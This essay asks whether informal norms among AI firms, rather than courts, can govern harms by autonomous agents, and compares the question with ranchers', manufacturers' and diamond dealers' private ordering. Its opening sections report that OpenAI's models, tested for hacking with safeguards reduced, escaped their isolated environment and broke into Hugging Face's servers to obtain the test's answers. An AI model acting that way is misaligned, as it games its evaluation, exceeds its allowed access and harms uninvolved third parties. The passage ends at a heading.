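# Whether informal norms among AI firms can govern harms caused by autonomous agents

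## What the question is and what a reader needs to know first

In July 2026, AI models belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a smaller firm whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this. OpenAI (2026) traced the break-in to an internal test of hacking ability, during which the models went after the test's answers on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face reported the attack to the authorities but said it did not want to sue. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, instead asked for the records of everything the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power.

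Firms settle many disputes this way, through requests, apologies and the threat of a damaged reputation, without going to court. The Hugging Face case raises the question of whether informal norms between firms can replace courts when an AI agent causes harm.

Delangue's position shows why the answer is not obvious. In a television interview that Novak (2026) quotes in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, he said that AI needs more collaboration and less adversarial action, but also that Hugging Face is a "tiny startup" of about 200 people without the legal resources for a lawsuit. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a victim prefers to cooperate or lacks the resources to sue, and only a preference for cooperation is evidence that informal norms work. Delangue also said that legal frameworks should keep such attacks illegal and hold the companies accountable.

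### Agents, and how a test can do harm

An AI agent is an AI system that takes many steps on its own, such as running code or using websites, to complete a task. A chatbot only returns text, which affects the world only if someone reads it and acts on it. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that this passivity limits the harm a chatbot can do, and that wider concerns arise once a system can act directly. They also explain that an agent may do something nobody wanted because the real world is too complicated for anyone to list every act the agent should avoid. For example, an instruction to solve a set of hacking problems is unlikely to include a ban on stealing the answers from another company. Agents can also act quickly, which makes them even harder to supervise. In the interview in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Delangue put the July attack at about 17,000 actions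 in four and a half days, an average of between two and three a minute.

Lawyers have long used the word "agent" in another sense. In the law of agency, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. A human agent who oversteps may have to pay damages and may face criminal penalties. Neither applies to software, as Riedl and Desai note, so any penalty for what an AI agent does has to fall on a company or person behind it. The penalty will help only if that company or person then builds, tests or supervises agents differently.

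The companies that develop advanced AI models, known as labs, test them for dangerous abilities. Models on public sale refuse many harmful requests, and separate filtering programs block others. A lab that left these safeguards on during a hacking test would learn how well they work but little about how well the model can hack, which the lab needs to know in case someone gets around them. OpenAI therefore ran its July test with the models' refusals reduced and the filters off. Labs run such tests on computers with little or no connection to the internet, but any remaining opening, even one for installing software, may have a flaw that the models can find. OpenAI's models found one and got online, where they could reach the servers of other companies, including Hugging Face, which had no part in the test and no say in the precautions.

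### What a court could do

Tort law allows people who have been harmed to claim compensation when no contract covers the matter. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for AI agents, breaks such a claim into three steps. The injured party identifies a harm, shows that a particular actor was responsible for it, and proves that reasonable care would have prevented it. Agents make every step harder. The harm may be immaterial, or visible only at a large scale. Several companies may have helped build and run the agent, and the people it affects may never learn that an agent was involved or whose it was. Hugging Face learned that the agent that attacked it was OpenAI's because OpenAI disclosed it. Until then, Delangue had only suspected that the attacker came from a leading lab, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its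 own*.

The usual ground for a claim is negligence, the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances. Such a claim depends heavily on whether the type of harm was foreseeable. A break-in is the type of harm to expect if an agent escapes from a hacking test with its safeguards off, so it seems a weak defence for a lab to say that nobody could have predicted the agent's route. A better defence is that the lab took care, since OpenAI had isolated the test and the models got out through a previously unknown flaw. A court would then have to decide whether that isolation was enough, and Interface notes that courts look for guidance to industry standards and best practices, among other things. The labs' own customs would therefore help determine what the law requires of them.

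Negligence is a high bar for plaintiffs while norms of reasonable AI safety practice are still emerging, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). In the same article, the law professor Ryan Calo argues that negligence law can still push companies toward stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Further incidents may make negligence easier to prove. If break-ins by agents become more frequent, plaintiffs could more easily argue that the next one was foreseeable, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

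Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it behaved reasonably. Courts usually reserve this rule for abnormally dangerous activities. It is attractive for harms caused by agents because a victim would not have to prove that the lab was careless, and the evidence for that is inside the lab, where the victim cannot easily get it. Calo nevertheless thinks US courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful.

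Breaking into a computer may also be an offence in itself. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, imposes both criminal and civil liability (Alston & Bird, 2026). A person who knowingly did what OpenAI's models did would have committed a crime. But the statute requires intent, and it is unclear whose intent would count when no person chose the target. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) therefore treats a company's exposure under the Act as an open question. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* identifies a possible gap in Britain's equivalent, which dates from 1990, because legislators have yet to decide whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can do such harm.

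A claimant who wins usually receives damages, which are money meant to make up for the loss. A court can also grant an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. In September 2026, a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, though Hugging Face itself had not sued (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants an injunction to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

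Many disputes never reach a judgment because the parties settle, ending the matter on terms they agree on themselves. The terms may include an in-kind remedy, which is compensation in something other than money, such as computing power, records or technical help. Each side bargains partly based on what a court would probably decide, an influence that lawyers call the shadow of the law. When nobody can predict what a court would decide, this influence is weaker and bargaining strength matters more.

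### Norms and private ordering

A norm is a rule, such as queuing, that people follow and enforce on one another without the state. Private ordering is the wider term for any making and enforcing of rules by private parties, whether by custom, by contract or through an association. Scholars have studied it among ranchers whose cattle strayed onto their neighbours' land, diamond traders and technology firms. A single event is rarely enough to show that a norm exists. OpenAI told Hugging Face, and then the public, that OpenAI's own models had done the damage. This disclosure is evidence of a norm only if other labs would do the same and would think worse of a lab that kept quiet.

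Informal norms have no police behind them, so the parties must enforce them themselves. The injured party may retaliate or refuse further business, which lawyers call self-help. Or it may impose a reputational sanction by telling others about the offender's conduct, so that they avoid or distrust the offender. Both work best against a repeat player, a party that expects to deal with the victim or the victim's associates again.

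A reputational sanction deters a firm only if several conditions hold. Other firms must hear what happened and believe it. They must have dealings with the offender and be willing to end them, even though the offender has done nothing to them. The business the offender could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it, must also exceed what it saves by taking less care. Suppose a lab saves $10 million by skimping on containment, which creates a one-in-ten chance of an incident that would cost it $50 million in lost business. The expected loss is $5 million, so on these invented figures the lab has no financial reason to change.

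Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, put the cost of the July incident to OpenAI in the millions. But bad publicity is a reputational sanction only if it makes those who hear of it warier of dealing with the offender. Hugging Face, the victim, instead joined an OpenAI programme that helps security teams use OpenAI's models for defence. That may be sensible cooperation, but it hardly punishes OpenAI.

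### Four jobs for any system

We can compare courts and customs by how well they establish what happened, compensate the victim, deter future cases, and make the rule known to others. A system may do one of these well and another badly.

A court can order a company to hand over documents and make its staff testify under oath. Under informal norms, others see only what the offender chooses to share or can be shamed into sharing. When an agent causes harm, the key evidence is the trace, a record of what the engineers asked the agent to do and the steps it took. Delangue told CBS News that traces would show whether a person, the surrounding system or the AI had made the mistake, but in this case the lab held them. OpenAI brought in two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings. That is much better than saying nothing,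 but it gives the victim no right to see anything.

Compensation is simpler in principle, because damages follow the size of the loss. The computing power that Delangue asked for was less closely tied to the loss, since he wanted the Hugging Face community to use it to build cyber defences, which would help prevent future attacks more than make up for the last one. This may still suit both sides, because computing power probably costs a large lab less to give than it would cost a small company to buy.

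Deterrence means leaving the firm that caused the harm, and others in its position, worse off if they are careless than if they take care. Compensation often deters too, but a payment that fully compensates a small victim may be too small to deter a large lab.

The remaining job is to tell people outside the dispute what the rule is. A court that publishes its judgment gives reasons, and the judgment may become a precedent, an earlier decision that later parties can use to predict how a court will treat a similar case. Outsiders learn little from a private settlement, even a generous one. Firms that rely on custom can publish accounts of what went wrong, as both companies did in July, but nobody can count on the next firm to do so. Delangue himself has called for mandatory disclosure of cyberattacks by agents, which would have the state require something that custom might not provide.

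### Where informal norms may fail

Four conditions could keep informal norms from doing these jobs. The victim may be an outsider to the industry, with no business to withdraw from the lab and no influence among the firms whose opinion the lab cares about. Power may be so unequal that the weaker party forgives because it has no alternative. Incidents may recur, so that forgiveness that made sense after one accident ends up permitting many more. And there may be no precedent, so neither side knows what a court would award and other firms cannot tell what would happen to them in the same position.

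It is uncertain how far any of this applies to AI agents, because the application is new and rests mostly on analogy with older trades and on a few months of events in 2026, many of them known only from company statements and press reports. The analogy is fair in some respects, since the leading labs are few and have reason to care what their customers and partners think of them. It is strained in others, because an agent can take thousands of actions within days and its victim may be unable to tell who sent it. A stray cow does damage slowly, and the farmer who finds it in the field can usually find out who owns it.

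## 1960 to 1991: how ranchers and manufacturers settled disputes without courts

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) used stray cattle to ask how much it matters whom the law holds liable, and they have been a standard example in this field ever since. He imagined a rancher and a farmer on neighbouring land with no fence between them. The farmer's crop sells for $1 a ton. One steer destroys one ton a year, two destroy three, three destroy six and four destroy ten, so the third steer adds $3 to the annual damage.

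Coase did not say what the third steer would earn the rancher, but suppose it is $2 a year before he pays for any crops. If he is liable for the $3 of crops the steer would destroy, he will not keep it. If he is not liable, the farmer bears the $3 loss and would be better off paying the rancher any smaller sum to give up the steer. The rancher would accept anything above $2, so they should agree on a sum in between, and the steer goes under either rule. A steer worth $4 would stay under either rule, since the rancher could afford the damages if he were liable and would turn down the farmer's money if he were not. Coase concluded that the herd would be the same size whether or not the rancher was liable. Liability affects only who ends up richer, although both sides must know the rule before they can bargain around it.

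They would also look for the cheapest way to avoid the damage. Fencing the crop costs $9 a year, so a liable rancher would fence if he kept four steers, which destroy $10 of crops, but not if he kept three, which destroy $6. Sometimes the cheapest option is not to plant. A field that costs $10 to cultivate and yields a crop worth $12 earns the farmer $2. If the cattle would do $3 of damage there, a liable rancher gains by paying the farmer, say, $2.50 to leave the field unplanted.

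This assumes that bargaining costs nothing. Real neighbours have to find out what the law is, reach a deal and enforce it, and economists call the expense and effort transaction costs. Coase knew that these costs could prevent a bargain. Still, his example yields the testable prediction that changing the rule on stray cattle will change who pays but not how people ranch and farm.

### Manufacturers who seldom sued

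The law professor Stewart Macaulay asked in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963) how much companies relied on contract law when dealing with one another. He interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. He warned that the sample might be considerably biased, because all but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin, and 17 made machinery while none made food or textiles.

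A buyer who orders 1,000 parts and then cancels has broken a contract, and by law owes the seller its expenses so far and the profit it expected to make. But all ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about this expected to be able to cancel and pay only for major expenses such as scrapped steel, and all 17 salespeople said they often had to accept this. One lawyer's clients objected when he called this a breach of contract, because they thought of it as cancelling an order.

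Manufacturers often traded without a binding contract. Buyers and sellers each sent forms with their own terms printed in small type on the back, the terms conflicted, and hardly anyone read them. When a packaging manufacturer checked samples of its orders from 1953 to 1956, it found that between 59.5% and 75% lacked either agreed terms or a binding contract. Yet lawsuits were rare. None of the 12 purchasing agents and ten sales managers Macaulay asked had been involved in a contract case that went through trial. Private contracts accounted for only 2,779 of the 58,293 civil cases filed in the federal trial courts in the 1961 fiscal year.

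Firms could manage without the law because they had other ways to punish bad conduct. Macaulay describes two norms that businessmen widely accepted, that a firm should keep its commitments and that it should stand behind its product. A salesman might have dealt with the same purchasing agent for 25 years, and he had to face the angry customer when his company delivered late, so he put pressure on the production staff. A disappointed buyer could withhold payment, place the next order elsewhere or complain to other buyers at a trade association meeting. Some buyers sent their suppliers report cards with grades. A lawsuit took executives away from their work and often ended the relationship.

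Firms were more willing to sue when they had no relationship left to protect. Macaulay thought the most common business contract cases to reach the appeal courts involved dealers whose manufacturers had cancelled their franchises. A car dealer in that position had already lost the business, still had to pay the lease on his showroom, and had some chance of winning.

A lack of lawsuits did not always mean that both sides were content. Car makers wrote contracts that left their suppliers with few or no legal rights, and General Motors' suppliers mostly dealt on its terms. Satisfied and dependent suppliers would both stay out of court, and the same difficulty arises with Hugging Face. Legal rights also affected negotiations in which nobody mentioned them because, as Macaulay noticed, it makes a difference whether one side is demanding a right or begging for a favour. Attitudes to the law also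 varied within companies. Sales departments disliked contracts because they got in the way of sales, while finance departments and outside lawyers tended to favour them.

Matthew Braham later criticized Macaulay for having no proper sample or statistics. In a reply that appears in Indisputably's *Stone Soup Mini-Course*, Macaulay said that Braham had misunderstood the argument and that many researchers had found something similar in very different places. Those findings are a good answer to doubts that the pattern exists, but they do not establish how common it is.

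### Ranchers in Shasta County

Two decades after Macaulay, the law professor Robert Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, compared Coase's example with how real ranchers behaved. He chose Shasta County in northern California because the law on stray cattle varied within the county. Most of it was open range, where a rancher whose cattle strayed onto unfenced land generally owed nothing for the damage, even if he had been careless. In closed range he was, with rare exceptions, strictly liable. The elected county board could convert open range to closed range. It converted 56 square miles around the hamlet of Round Mountain in 1973, but refused to convert nearby Oak Run in 1982. This let Ellickson compare neighbours who lived under different rules and examine what changed when the rule did.

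He conducted 73 interviews, most of them in the summer of 1982. Twenty-eight were with landowners: 11 ranchers, four farmers and 13 owners of "ranchettes", small rural plots that often belonged to retirees or to younger people from the cities. The others were with people who knew about such disputes through their work, including judges, lawyers, insurance adjusters and county officials. He did not pick the landowners at random, and they were probably older, wealthier and more active in local affairs than their neighbours. To check what they told him, he searched court records and compared aerial photographs from before and after the 1973 change.

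Of the 25 landowners he asked, 21 knew which kind of range they lived in, though a recent political fight at Oak Run had probably taught many of them. They knew much less about the legal consequences. Most wrongly believed that a cattleman in open range never has to pay for damage by his cattle. He had to pay if they broke through a proper fence or if he had deliberately driven them onto the land. The professionals were worse informed in some respects. They wrongly assumed that liability in closed range depended on negligence, and one insurance adjuster thought the whole county was closed range.

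These mistakes had little effect on disputes over stray cattle, because nearly everyone followed the norm that an owner is responsible for what his animals do. Ranchers defended it in moral terms. One compared letting cattle eat a neighbour's grass to sitting down uninvited to a dinner that the neighbour's wife had cooked. Another, whom Ellickson calls Kevin O'Hara, insisted on paying for less than $100 worth of corn that his cattle had destroyed. He said that he felt responsible and that the law had nothing to do with it.

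Coase's example correctly suggested that changing the liability rule would not affect such things as the quality of fences between neighbours. But it assumed that neighbours know the law and can easily bargain around it. In Shasta County they ignored the law, because learning and enforcing it was too much trouble over some lost grass and they had a simpler rule of their own. Ellickson therefore concluded that the law did not influence how they settled their disputes, even as a background to bargaining.

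### From a telephone call to a lawyer

People who found a stray cow usually telephoned its owner. The call was a favour, since a valuable animal was loose, and an owner who was a good neighbour apologised, thanked the caller and fetched the cow quickly. If separating it from the herd was too much trouble, the caller might feed it for weeks or months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, without asking for money. Ranchers were willing to be generous because they expected their own cattle to stray too. Wild deer also ate their grass, so small losses seemed a normal part of country life.

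A neighbour who suffered most of the losses kept a mental account of them. Neighbours also dealt with one another over water, fence repairs and the volunteer fire department, so a debt in one matter could cancel a debt in another. Some people liked to be owed, as Larry Brennan did after he lost six or seven tons of hay, worth $300 to $500, to the rancher Frank Ellis's cattle. Ellis offered to replace the hay from his own barn. Brennan declined, partly because he blamed himself for leaving it unfenced and partly because he expected to have more influence over Ellis if Ellis owed him.

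If the owner did not put things right, the victim complained and then gossiped. Families who had lived in the county for generations and meant to stay especially feared gossip. One resident deliberately spread the word about a cattleman who had been rude when he came to collect his animals, and got an apology.

Persistent offenders risked harm to their animals. A victim might drive the cattle somewhere very inconvenient or threaten to kill them. Six landowners volunteered to Ellickson that they had made such threats, and he learned of two people who had shot trespassing cattle, which is a crime in California. One rancher warned an official that he wanted to castrate a neighbour's bull. The official said he would have "deaf ears", and the rancher said he later did so. Ellickson thought that fear of physical retaliation was one of the main reasons for good order in the county.

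Newcomers were more likely to call a county official, who would find the owner and perhaps mention that the range could be closed. Demands for money were rarer, because people thought them unneighbourly. Ellickson explains that if your goat eats your neighbour's tomatoes, you should help to replant them. Delangue also asked for help in kind when he requested records and computing power, though a Shasta rancher would probably not have put a price on it. Ranchers even discouraged one another from offering to pay. When one of them compensated a victim many decades earlier, other cattlemen rebuked him for setting an unfortunate precedent.

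Residents turned to lawyers only as a last resort. In most years nobody in the county filed a private lawsuit over trespassing livestock, and Ellickson found only two disputes in his study area where the victim had hired a lawyer. In one, Tom Hailey found a neighbour's cattle on his land. The neighbour acted as if they had wandered in, but Hailey discovered a block of salt that someone had evidently put there for them. He consulted a lawyer and got a small payment. Other residents regarded both men as outsiders. The second dispute involved Frank Ellis.

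### The rancher who did not care

Ellis moved to Oak Run in about 1973. By 1981 his men were running two to three thousand cattle and driving them across other people's unfenced land, which they used as free pasture. Ellis and the residents Ellickson interviewed all thought that open range gave him the right to do this. They were wrong, because open range excused accidental trespass and his men put the cattle there deliberately. At least eight ranchette owners built fences to keep his cattle out.

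Gossip had no effect on Ellis, because he did not care what small landowners thought of him. They then complained to the directors of the county Cattlemen's Association, reasoning that he would care what other large ranchers thought, but he did not. Some residents reportedly stole his cattle. Doug Heinz, a newcomer, seized three cows that had broken through his fence, kept them for three months and sued Ellis for $750. Ellis sued him back for more than $11,000 and accused him of shooting two other cows, which Heinz denied. They settled, and Ellis's insurance company paid Heinz $400.

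By then Heinz had turned to politics. In late 1981 he submitted a petition with 42 signatures to close 96 square miles of range. A rival petition to keep the range open drew 146 signatures. John Caton, who represented the area on the county board, let Ellis know that his position would depend largely on whether Ellis fenced three miles of dangerous road. Ellis grudgingly built the fence, and in February 1982 the board unanimously rejected Heinz's petition. Ellis's banks were already seizing his cattle because he could not pay his debts. He left the county in May and, as a parting shot, had the fence torn down.

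Ellis responded to a threatened change in the law and to his creditors, but hardly at all to his neighbours' opinion of him. The president of the Cattlemen's Association explained that informal pressure would not work on someone who had not been in the county very long. Reputation may not restrain a repeat offender, because it restrains people who expect to need their neighbours' goodwill later. Economists model reputation as a repeated game for this reason.

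The law also mattered when cattle wandered onto roads. A former district attorney, who served from 1965 to 1979, could not recall any prosecution for cattle trespass on private land, but the county did prosecute one owner after 26 phone calls about animals on the roads. Many residents believed that closing the range would make ranchers much more liable for collisions with cars. Ellickson considered this belief exaggerated, but ranchers acted on it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, which discusses Ellickson's *Order Without Law* (1991), ranchers who could not afford fences gave up their grazing leases in an area after a closure. Drivers were the most like outsider victims of all the people the cattle harmed. A driver passing through has no mental account with the rancher and may suffer far worse than a trampled vegetable garden. In the drivers' case, the law, or a mistaken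 idea of it, did influence where ranchers grazed their cattle.

### The hypothesis about close-knit groups

*Order Without Law* draws from these findings the general hypothesis that members of a close-knit group develop and maintain norms that maximise their total welfare in everyday dealings with one another. A group is close-knit if informal power is spread widely among its members, so that each has some means of rewarding or punishing the others, and if the information they need to do so, chiefly who did what to whom, circulates easily among them.

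In the hypothesis, welfare includes whatever the members value, such as leisure, status and friendship as well as money. The hypothesis concerns their total welfare, so a norm can fit it and still leave some members worse off. The word "everyday" excludes norms of charity and basic ground rules such as the bans on murder and deliberate theft. The hypothesis covers only dealings between members, so it does not predict that their norms will benefit anyone else.

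The Shasta norms fit it fairly well. Holding owners responsible makes controlling cattle the job of those who can usually do it most cheaply, and overlooking small losses saves both sides the expense of a claim. If everyone both causes and suffers such losses, they roughly cancel out.

Ellickson (1989), in *A Hypothesis of Wealth-Maximizing Norms*, also applied the idea to whalers, who had to decide who owned a whale that more than one ship had hunted. He argued that they adapted their rules to the animals they hunted. British crews off Greenland in the eighteenth century followed a rule called "fast-fish, loose-fish", under which a whale belonged to a boat while it was attached by harpoon and line, but anyone could take it if it broke free. This suited right whales, which are slow. Sperm whales swim faster and fight harder, and a crew that had to stay attached to one could lose its boat.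 Crews hunting sperm whales therefore followed a different rule, "iron holds the whale", under which the first crew to harpoon a whale kept its claim as long as the crew continued the chase, even if the line broke.

Neither rule limited how many whales a crew could kill, and a crew that spared a whale would probably lose it to another ship. The rules therefore kept peace among whalers while they depleted the stock, to the detriment of later generations. *Order Without Law* gives a milder example, which Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law* mentions: professors photocopy each other's articles in breach of copyright. This suits professors, who want to read and be read, and any loss falls mainly on publishers. AI labs that forgave one another's break-ins might likewise benefit, while the harm fell on people whose data were on the servers.

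### Objections

The historian Robert Deal accepts that whalers rarely went to court and fought even less often, but he disputes Ellickson's account of why. His *Fast-Fish, Loose-Fish* traces "iron holds the whale" to earlier hunts for bowhead and right whales in the North Atlantic, so whalers cannot have invented it to cope with sperm whales. In *The Judicial Invention of Property Norms* (2011), he also found that crews in the Sea of Okhotsk, off eastern Russia, had no settled rule. They settled each dispute by common sense, because they knew one another and losing time to a quarrel was expensive. If he is right, a close-knit group can settle its disputes peacefully for years without developing a norm that makes the next outcome predictable. A run of friendly settlements between AI firms would therefore be weak evidence that a rule existed.

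Other critics doubt that close-knit groups serve even their own members well. Eric Posner's *Law, Economics, and Inefficient Norms* (1996) argues that, under various plausible conditions, their norms leave members with less than they could have gained by cooperating fully. One reason, according to *Creating and Enforcing Norms* (1999), is that no one can raise a tax to pay for enforcing a norm, so people punish offenders at their own expense, and too few may bother. Most of Heinz's neighbours, for example, put up with Ellis's cattle and left the lawsuit to Heinz. Bad norms are also hard to get rid of, so it may be good that norms are hard to create.

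Ellickson can reply that he claimed only a tendency. When he first stated the hypothesis, at the end of the 1986 article, he limited it to groups without what he called "social imperfections". This limit protects the hypothesis from counterexamples but makes it harder to test, since a defender can usually find some imperfection in a group that produced a wasteful norm. Researchers have not settled the matter with better data. In their survey of the field, *Norms in Law and Economics* (2005), McAdams and Rasmusen report that systematic empirical study of norms has been surprisingly difficult.

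In *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, a study of farmers' disputes from the seventeenth to the nineteenth centuries, Karsten objects that Coase and Ellickson both assume, as economists do, that people are rational calculators. The ranchers did usually speak of right and wrong rather than costs. But a norm can save people money even if they did not adopt it for that reason, so their moral language does not refute the hypothesis.

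A more serious objection here is that members of a group differ. *What's So Private about Private Ordering* criticises scholars in this tradition for treating groups as uniform and ignoring their members' different incentives. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review essay on the book, emphasises the unequal power of ranchers and their neighbours. Someone with a vegetable garden and no cattle gains little from a custom of overlooking damage by cattle. When the board considered Heinz's petition, 13 people spoke against it and six in favour. One of his allies said he knew they would lose when he saw all the cowboy hats in the room.

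### What AI labs share with the ranchers

Like the ranchers, the leading labs are few and deal with one another often, as rivals, customers and suppliers. OpenAI and Hugging Face also deal with each other on more than one matter, since Hugging Face has joined OpenAI's security programme, so a favour in one could make up for a harm in another.

Shasta ranchers overlooked losses of tens or hundreds of dollars, and even they were more likely to ask for money when a loss was unusually large. The cost of a lawyer was enough to deter them from pursuing small losses, but it is small beside the $100 million of computing power that Delangue asked for. Ellickson's explanation therefore implies that firms with large losses will turn to the law more often, at least if they can afford to wait for the result. It is also unclear whether his hypothesis covers a break-in. The July attack resembled a stray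 herd in that nobody at OpenAI had chosen the target, but the models' actions were closer to burglary, and the hypothesis takes the rules against burglary as given.

Ranchers forgave damage partly because their own cattle would be in someone else's field next month. AI firms can't count on that balance, because a lab that runs many powerful agents is more likely to harm a company with fewer and weaker ones than to be harmed by it. That company also has no safe equivalent of the rancher's shotgun, since breaking into the lab's computers in retaliation could itself be a crime.

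Secrecy is another obstacle to informal enforcement among AI labs. Cattle graze in the open and carry their owner's brand, and a rancher who did not recognise a brand could ask a county inspector. Labs test their most capable models in private and have commercial and security reasons not to share the results. If an agent's victim cannot tell who sent it and the lab responsible says nothing, the other firms do not know which lab to gossip about.

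## 1990 to 2017: how diamond traders enforced their own rules, and why the system weakened

Diamond dealers, too, hide which stones they hold and whom they buy from, partly for fear of theft and partly because a dealer's profit depends on his contacts. In a review for the Independent Institute, Lee Benham puts the value of a pound of diamonds at more than $30 million and notes that stolen stones can easily re-enter the trade. For decades, dealers still sold stones to one another on credit, sealed deals with a handshake and seldom went to court, even though secrecy and hard-to-trace goods should make informal norms difficult to enforce.

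The law professor Lisa Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, explained how diamond traders enforced their own rules, using the rules of the New York Diamond Dealers Club and what dealers told her. The club had 2,000 members and, in most years, a waiting list. About 80% of the uncut diamonds entering the United States passed through a member's hands. The De Beers cartel controlled 80% to 85% of the world's supply. Ten times a year it offered boxes of stones at a fixed price to 150 to 200 chosen dealers, and anyone who turned down a box could expect no further invitations.

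Buyers often had 30 or 60 days to pay, roughly the time it takes to cut and polish a stone. These sales were therefore also loans from the seller, and the most common breach was failure to pay.

### Why dealers stayed out of court

Bernstein argues that the cost of writing formal contracts does not explain why dealers avoided them. Dealers already filled in weight slips and bills of sale, and wrote the terms of an offer on the sealed envelope that held the stone, so a standard contract would have added little expense.

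She gives more weight to what a court could award. A judgment in New York could take up to three years. Meanwhile an unpaid dealer, who often had little spare cash and could not easily borrow, might miss good deals or default on his own debts. A court would add interest to the debt but would usually treat the profit on missed deals as too speculative to count. The parties also could not safely agree in advance on a large sum for late payment, because courts strike down clauses they regard as penalties. A buyer who delayed payment could therefore expect to pay less than the delay had cost the seller.

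Dealers who sat as arbitrators were not much better than judges at estimating lost profits, but they ruled quickly, which kept those losses smaller. They could also impose penalties that a court would not. In one case a dealer accused another of stealing a stone. He later remembered where he had put it and apologised, but the whole club had already heard the accusation. The arbitrators ordered him to apologise in public and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

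The other attraction was secrecy. A lawsuit exposes the workings of the business, and dealers thought less of anyone involved in one, even a defendant who had done nothing wrong. But secrecy also made it harder for newcomers to compete and helped keep regulators away, as Bernstein acknowledges, so the dealers' rules were not necessarily good for their customers.

The dealers still relied partly on the state. Every member signed an agreement to arbitrate disputes with other members, and New York courts upheld it by refusing to hear such cases. The winner of an arbitration could also ask a court to confirm the award, giving it the force of a judgment. Winners rarely needed to, because a court hearing would have made the loser's default public and damaged his reputation. Two AI firms that have signed no such agreement have neither a tribunal to decide their disputes nor a court to enforce its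 awards.

### From a complaint to a picture on the wall

A member with a grievance filed a written complaint and paid a small fee. If the facts were not really in dispute, a committee of elected members could immediately fine the offender up to $1,000 or bar him from the trading hall for up to 20 days. Other cases went to conciliation, where a panel of three tried to get the parties to agree and could refund the fee if they did.

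If conciliation failed, the case went to arbitrators, who were also club members elected by the other members. They had to decide it within ten days of the hearing. The loser could appeal to a panel of five, but had to pay three times the original fee and deposit cash or security for the full judgment, which made an appeal a poor way to delay payment.

A dealer who lost a case and paid promptly could expect the club to keep it secret. If he did not comply within ten working days, the club posted its decision in the clubroom with his picture. It also informed the other members of the World Federation of Diamond Bourses, an association of 20 trading clubs, or bourses, around the world. Each bourse had promised to enforce the others' judgments as far as local law allowed. Most dealers often traded abroad, so a dealer who defaulted in New York could lose business in many countries.

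The club could also suspend or expel a defaulter. It preferred suspension, because an expelled member had nothing left to lose and might sue. Orthodox Jews had long dominated the trade, and a rabbinical court could also ban those who defaulted from taking part in the Jewish community.

About 150 disputes a year reached this system. Bernstein reports that conciliation settled 80% to 85% of them and that 30 to 40 a year went to judgment. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since settlement at that rate would leave only about 22 to 30, but on either count the great majority of complaints ended without a ruling. The number of disputes that dealers settled without complaining to the club is unknown.

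It is less clear how much the tribunal contributed. Dealers insisted that they offered the same terms to outsiders, who had no duty to arbitrate, and lawsuits were rare even between two non-members. Bernstein concluded that dealers kept their agreements mainly because they feared damage to their reputations, and that the club's main function was to strengthen that fear. Her conclusion relies heavily on dealers' own accounts of their behavior. There is also some evidence that arbitration mattered, since dealers who left a new club in Los Angeles in the early 1980s gave its lack of arbitration as one of their reasons.

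Outsiders could use the tribunal only if the member they were complaining about consented. Members often did, to avoid the cost and embarrassment of a court case. The member's colleagues would then judge the case.

### Rulings without reasons

The arbitrators announced who had won and what the loser must pay. They made no findings of fact and did not explain their reasoning, which made it harder for a disappointed party to accuse them of bias. There was also a reason to keep even the size of the award private. If the club had published only the sums, a dealer who made an honest mistake over a large stone would have looked worse than one who stole a small one. Publishing the facts as well would have led members to demand rules of evidence and other protections, which would have slowed the process.

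Arbitration rulings issued without a written opinion could mislead later parties. In one case, a dealer sold a diamond that had undergone a new treatment to hide flaws. He did not tell the buyer, and said he had not known the stone was treated. The arbitrators cancelled the sale but imposed only a very small fine, because the treatment was so new that a careful dealer would not have thought to ask about it. By the time they ruled, the treatment was well known, and they intended to fine the next offender very heavily. One arbitrator wanted to write an opinion to explain this. Without one, any dealer who heard about the case through gossip would have concluded that selling treated stones was a minor matter.

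AI firms could easily mislead one another in the same way. Suppose a lab pays little after a break-in because its agent used a flaw that nobody knew about. If the terms are private, other labs may hear about the small payment but not the reason for it, and conclude that break-ins cost little.

Unexplained rulings also make it harder to tell from a high settlement rate whether dealers knew the rules. Dealers told Bernstein that they settled partly because they could not predict what the arbitrators would do, and because the arbitrators tended to split the difference. Both sides settled simple cases of non-payment because they knew the rule, but they might settle complicated cases because neither side knew it.

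According to Richman's *Stateless Commerce* (2017), a later book on the trade by another law professor, arbitrators in New York remained free to rely on secular law, Jewish law or common sense, and earlier rulings did not bind them. As a compromise, the Israeli bourse published the principles behind its decisions in new kinds of case without naming the parties. The same practice would give AI firms something close to precedent while protecting their technical secrets.

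Secrecy can also keep warnings from people who need them. After a fraud involving diamond grading, a column in the trade publication IDEX Online argued that the New York club must have known who some of the culprits were, because they had admitted their part in the fraud during an arbitration. The column asked whether the club's leaders had warned other members not to buy from them. A rule that hides the misconduct of anyone who pays gives members a good reason to pay, but it leaves others exposed to someone who may do the same again.

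### How much restitution reputation can enforce

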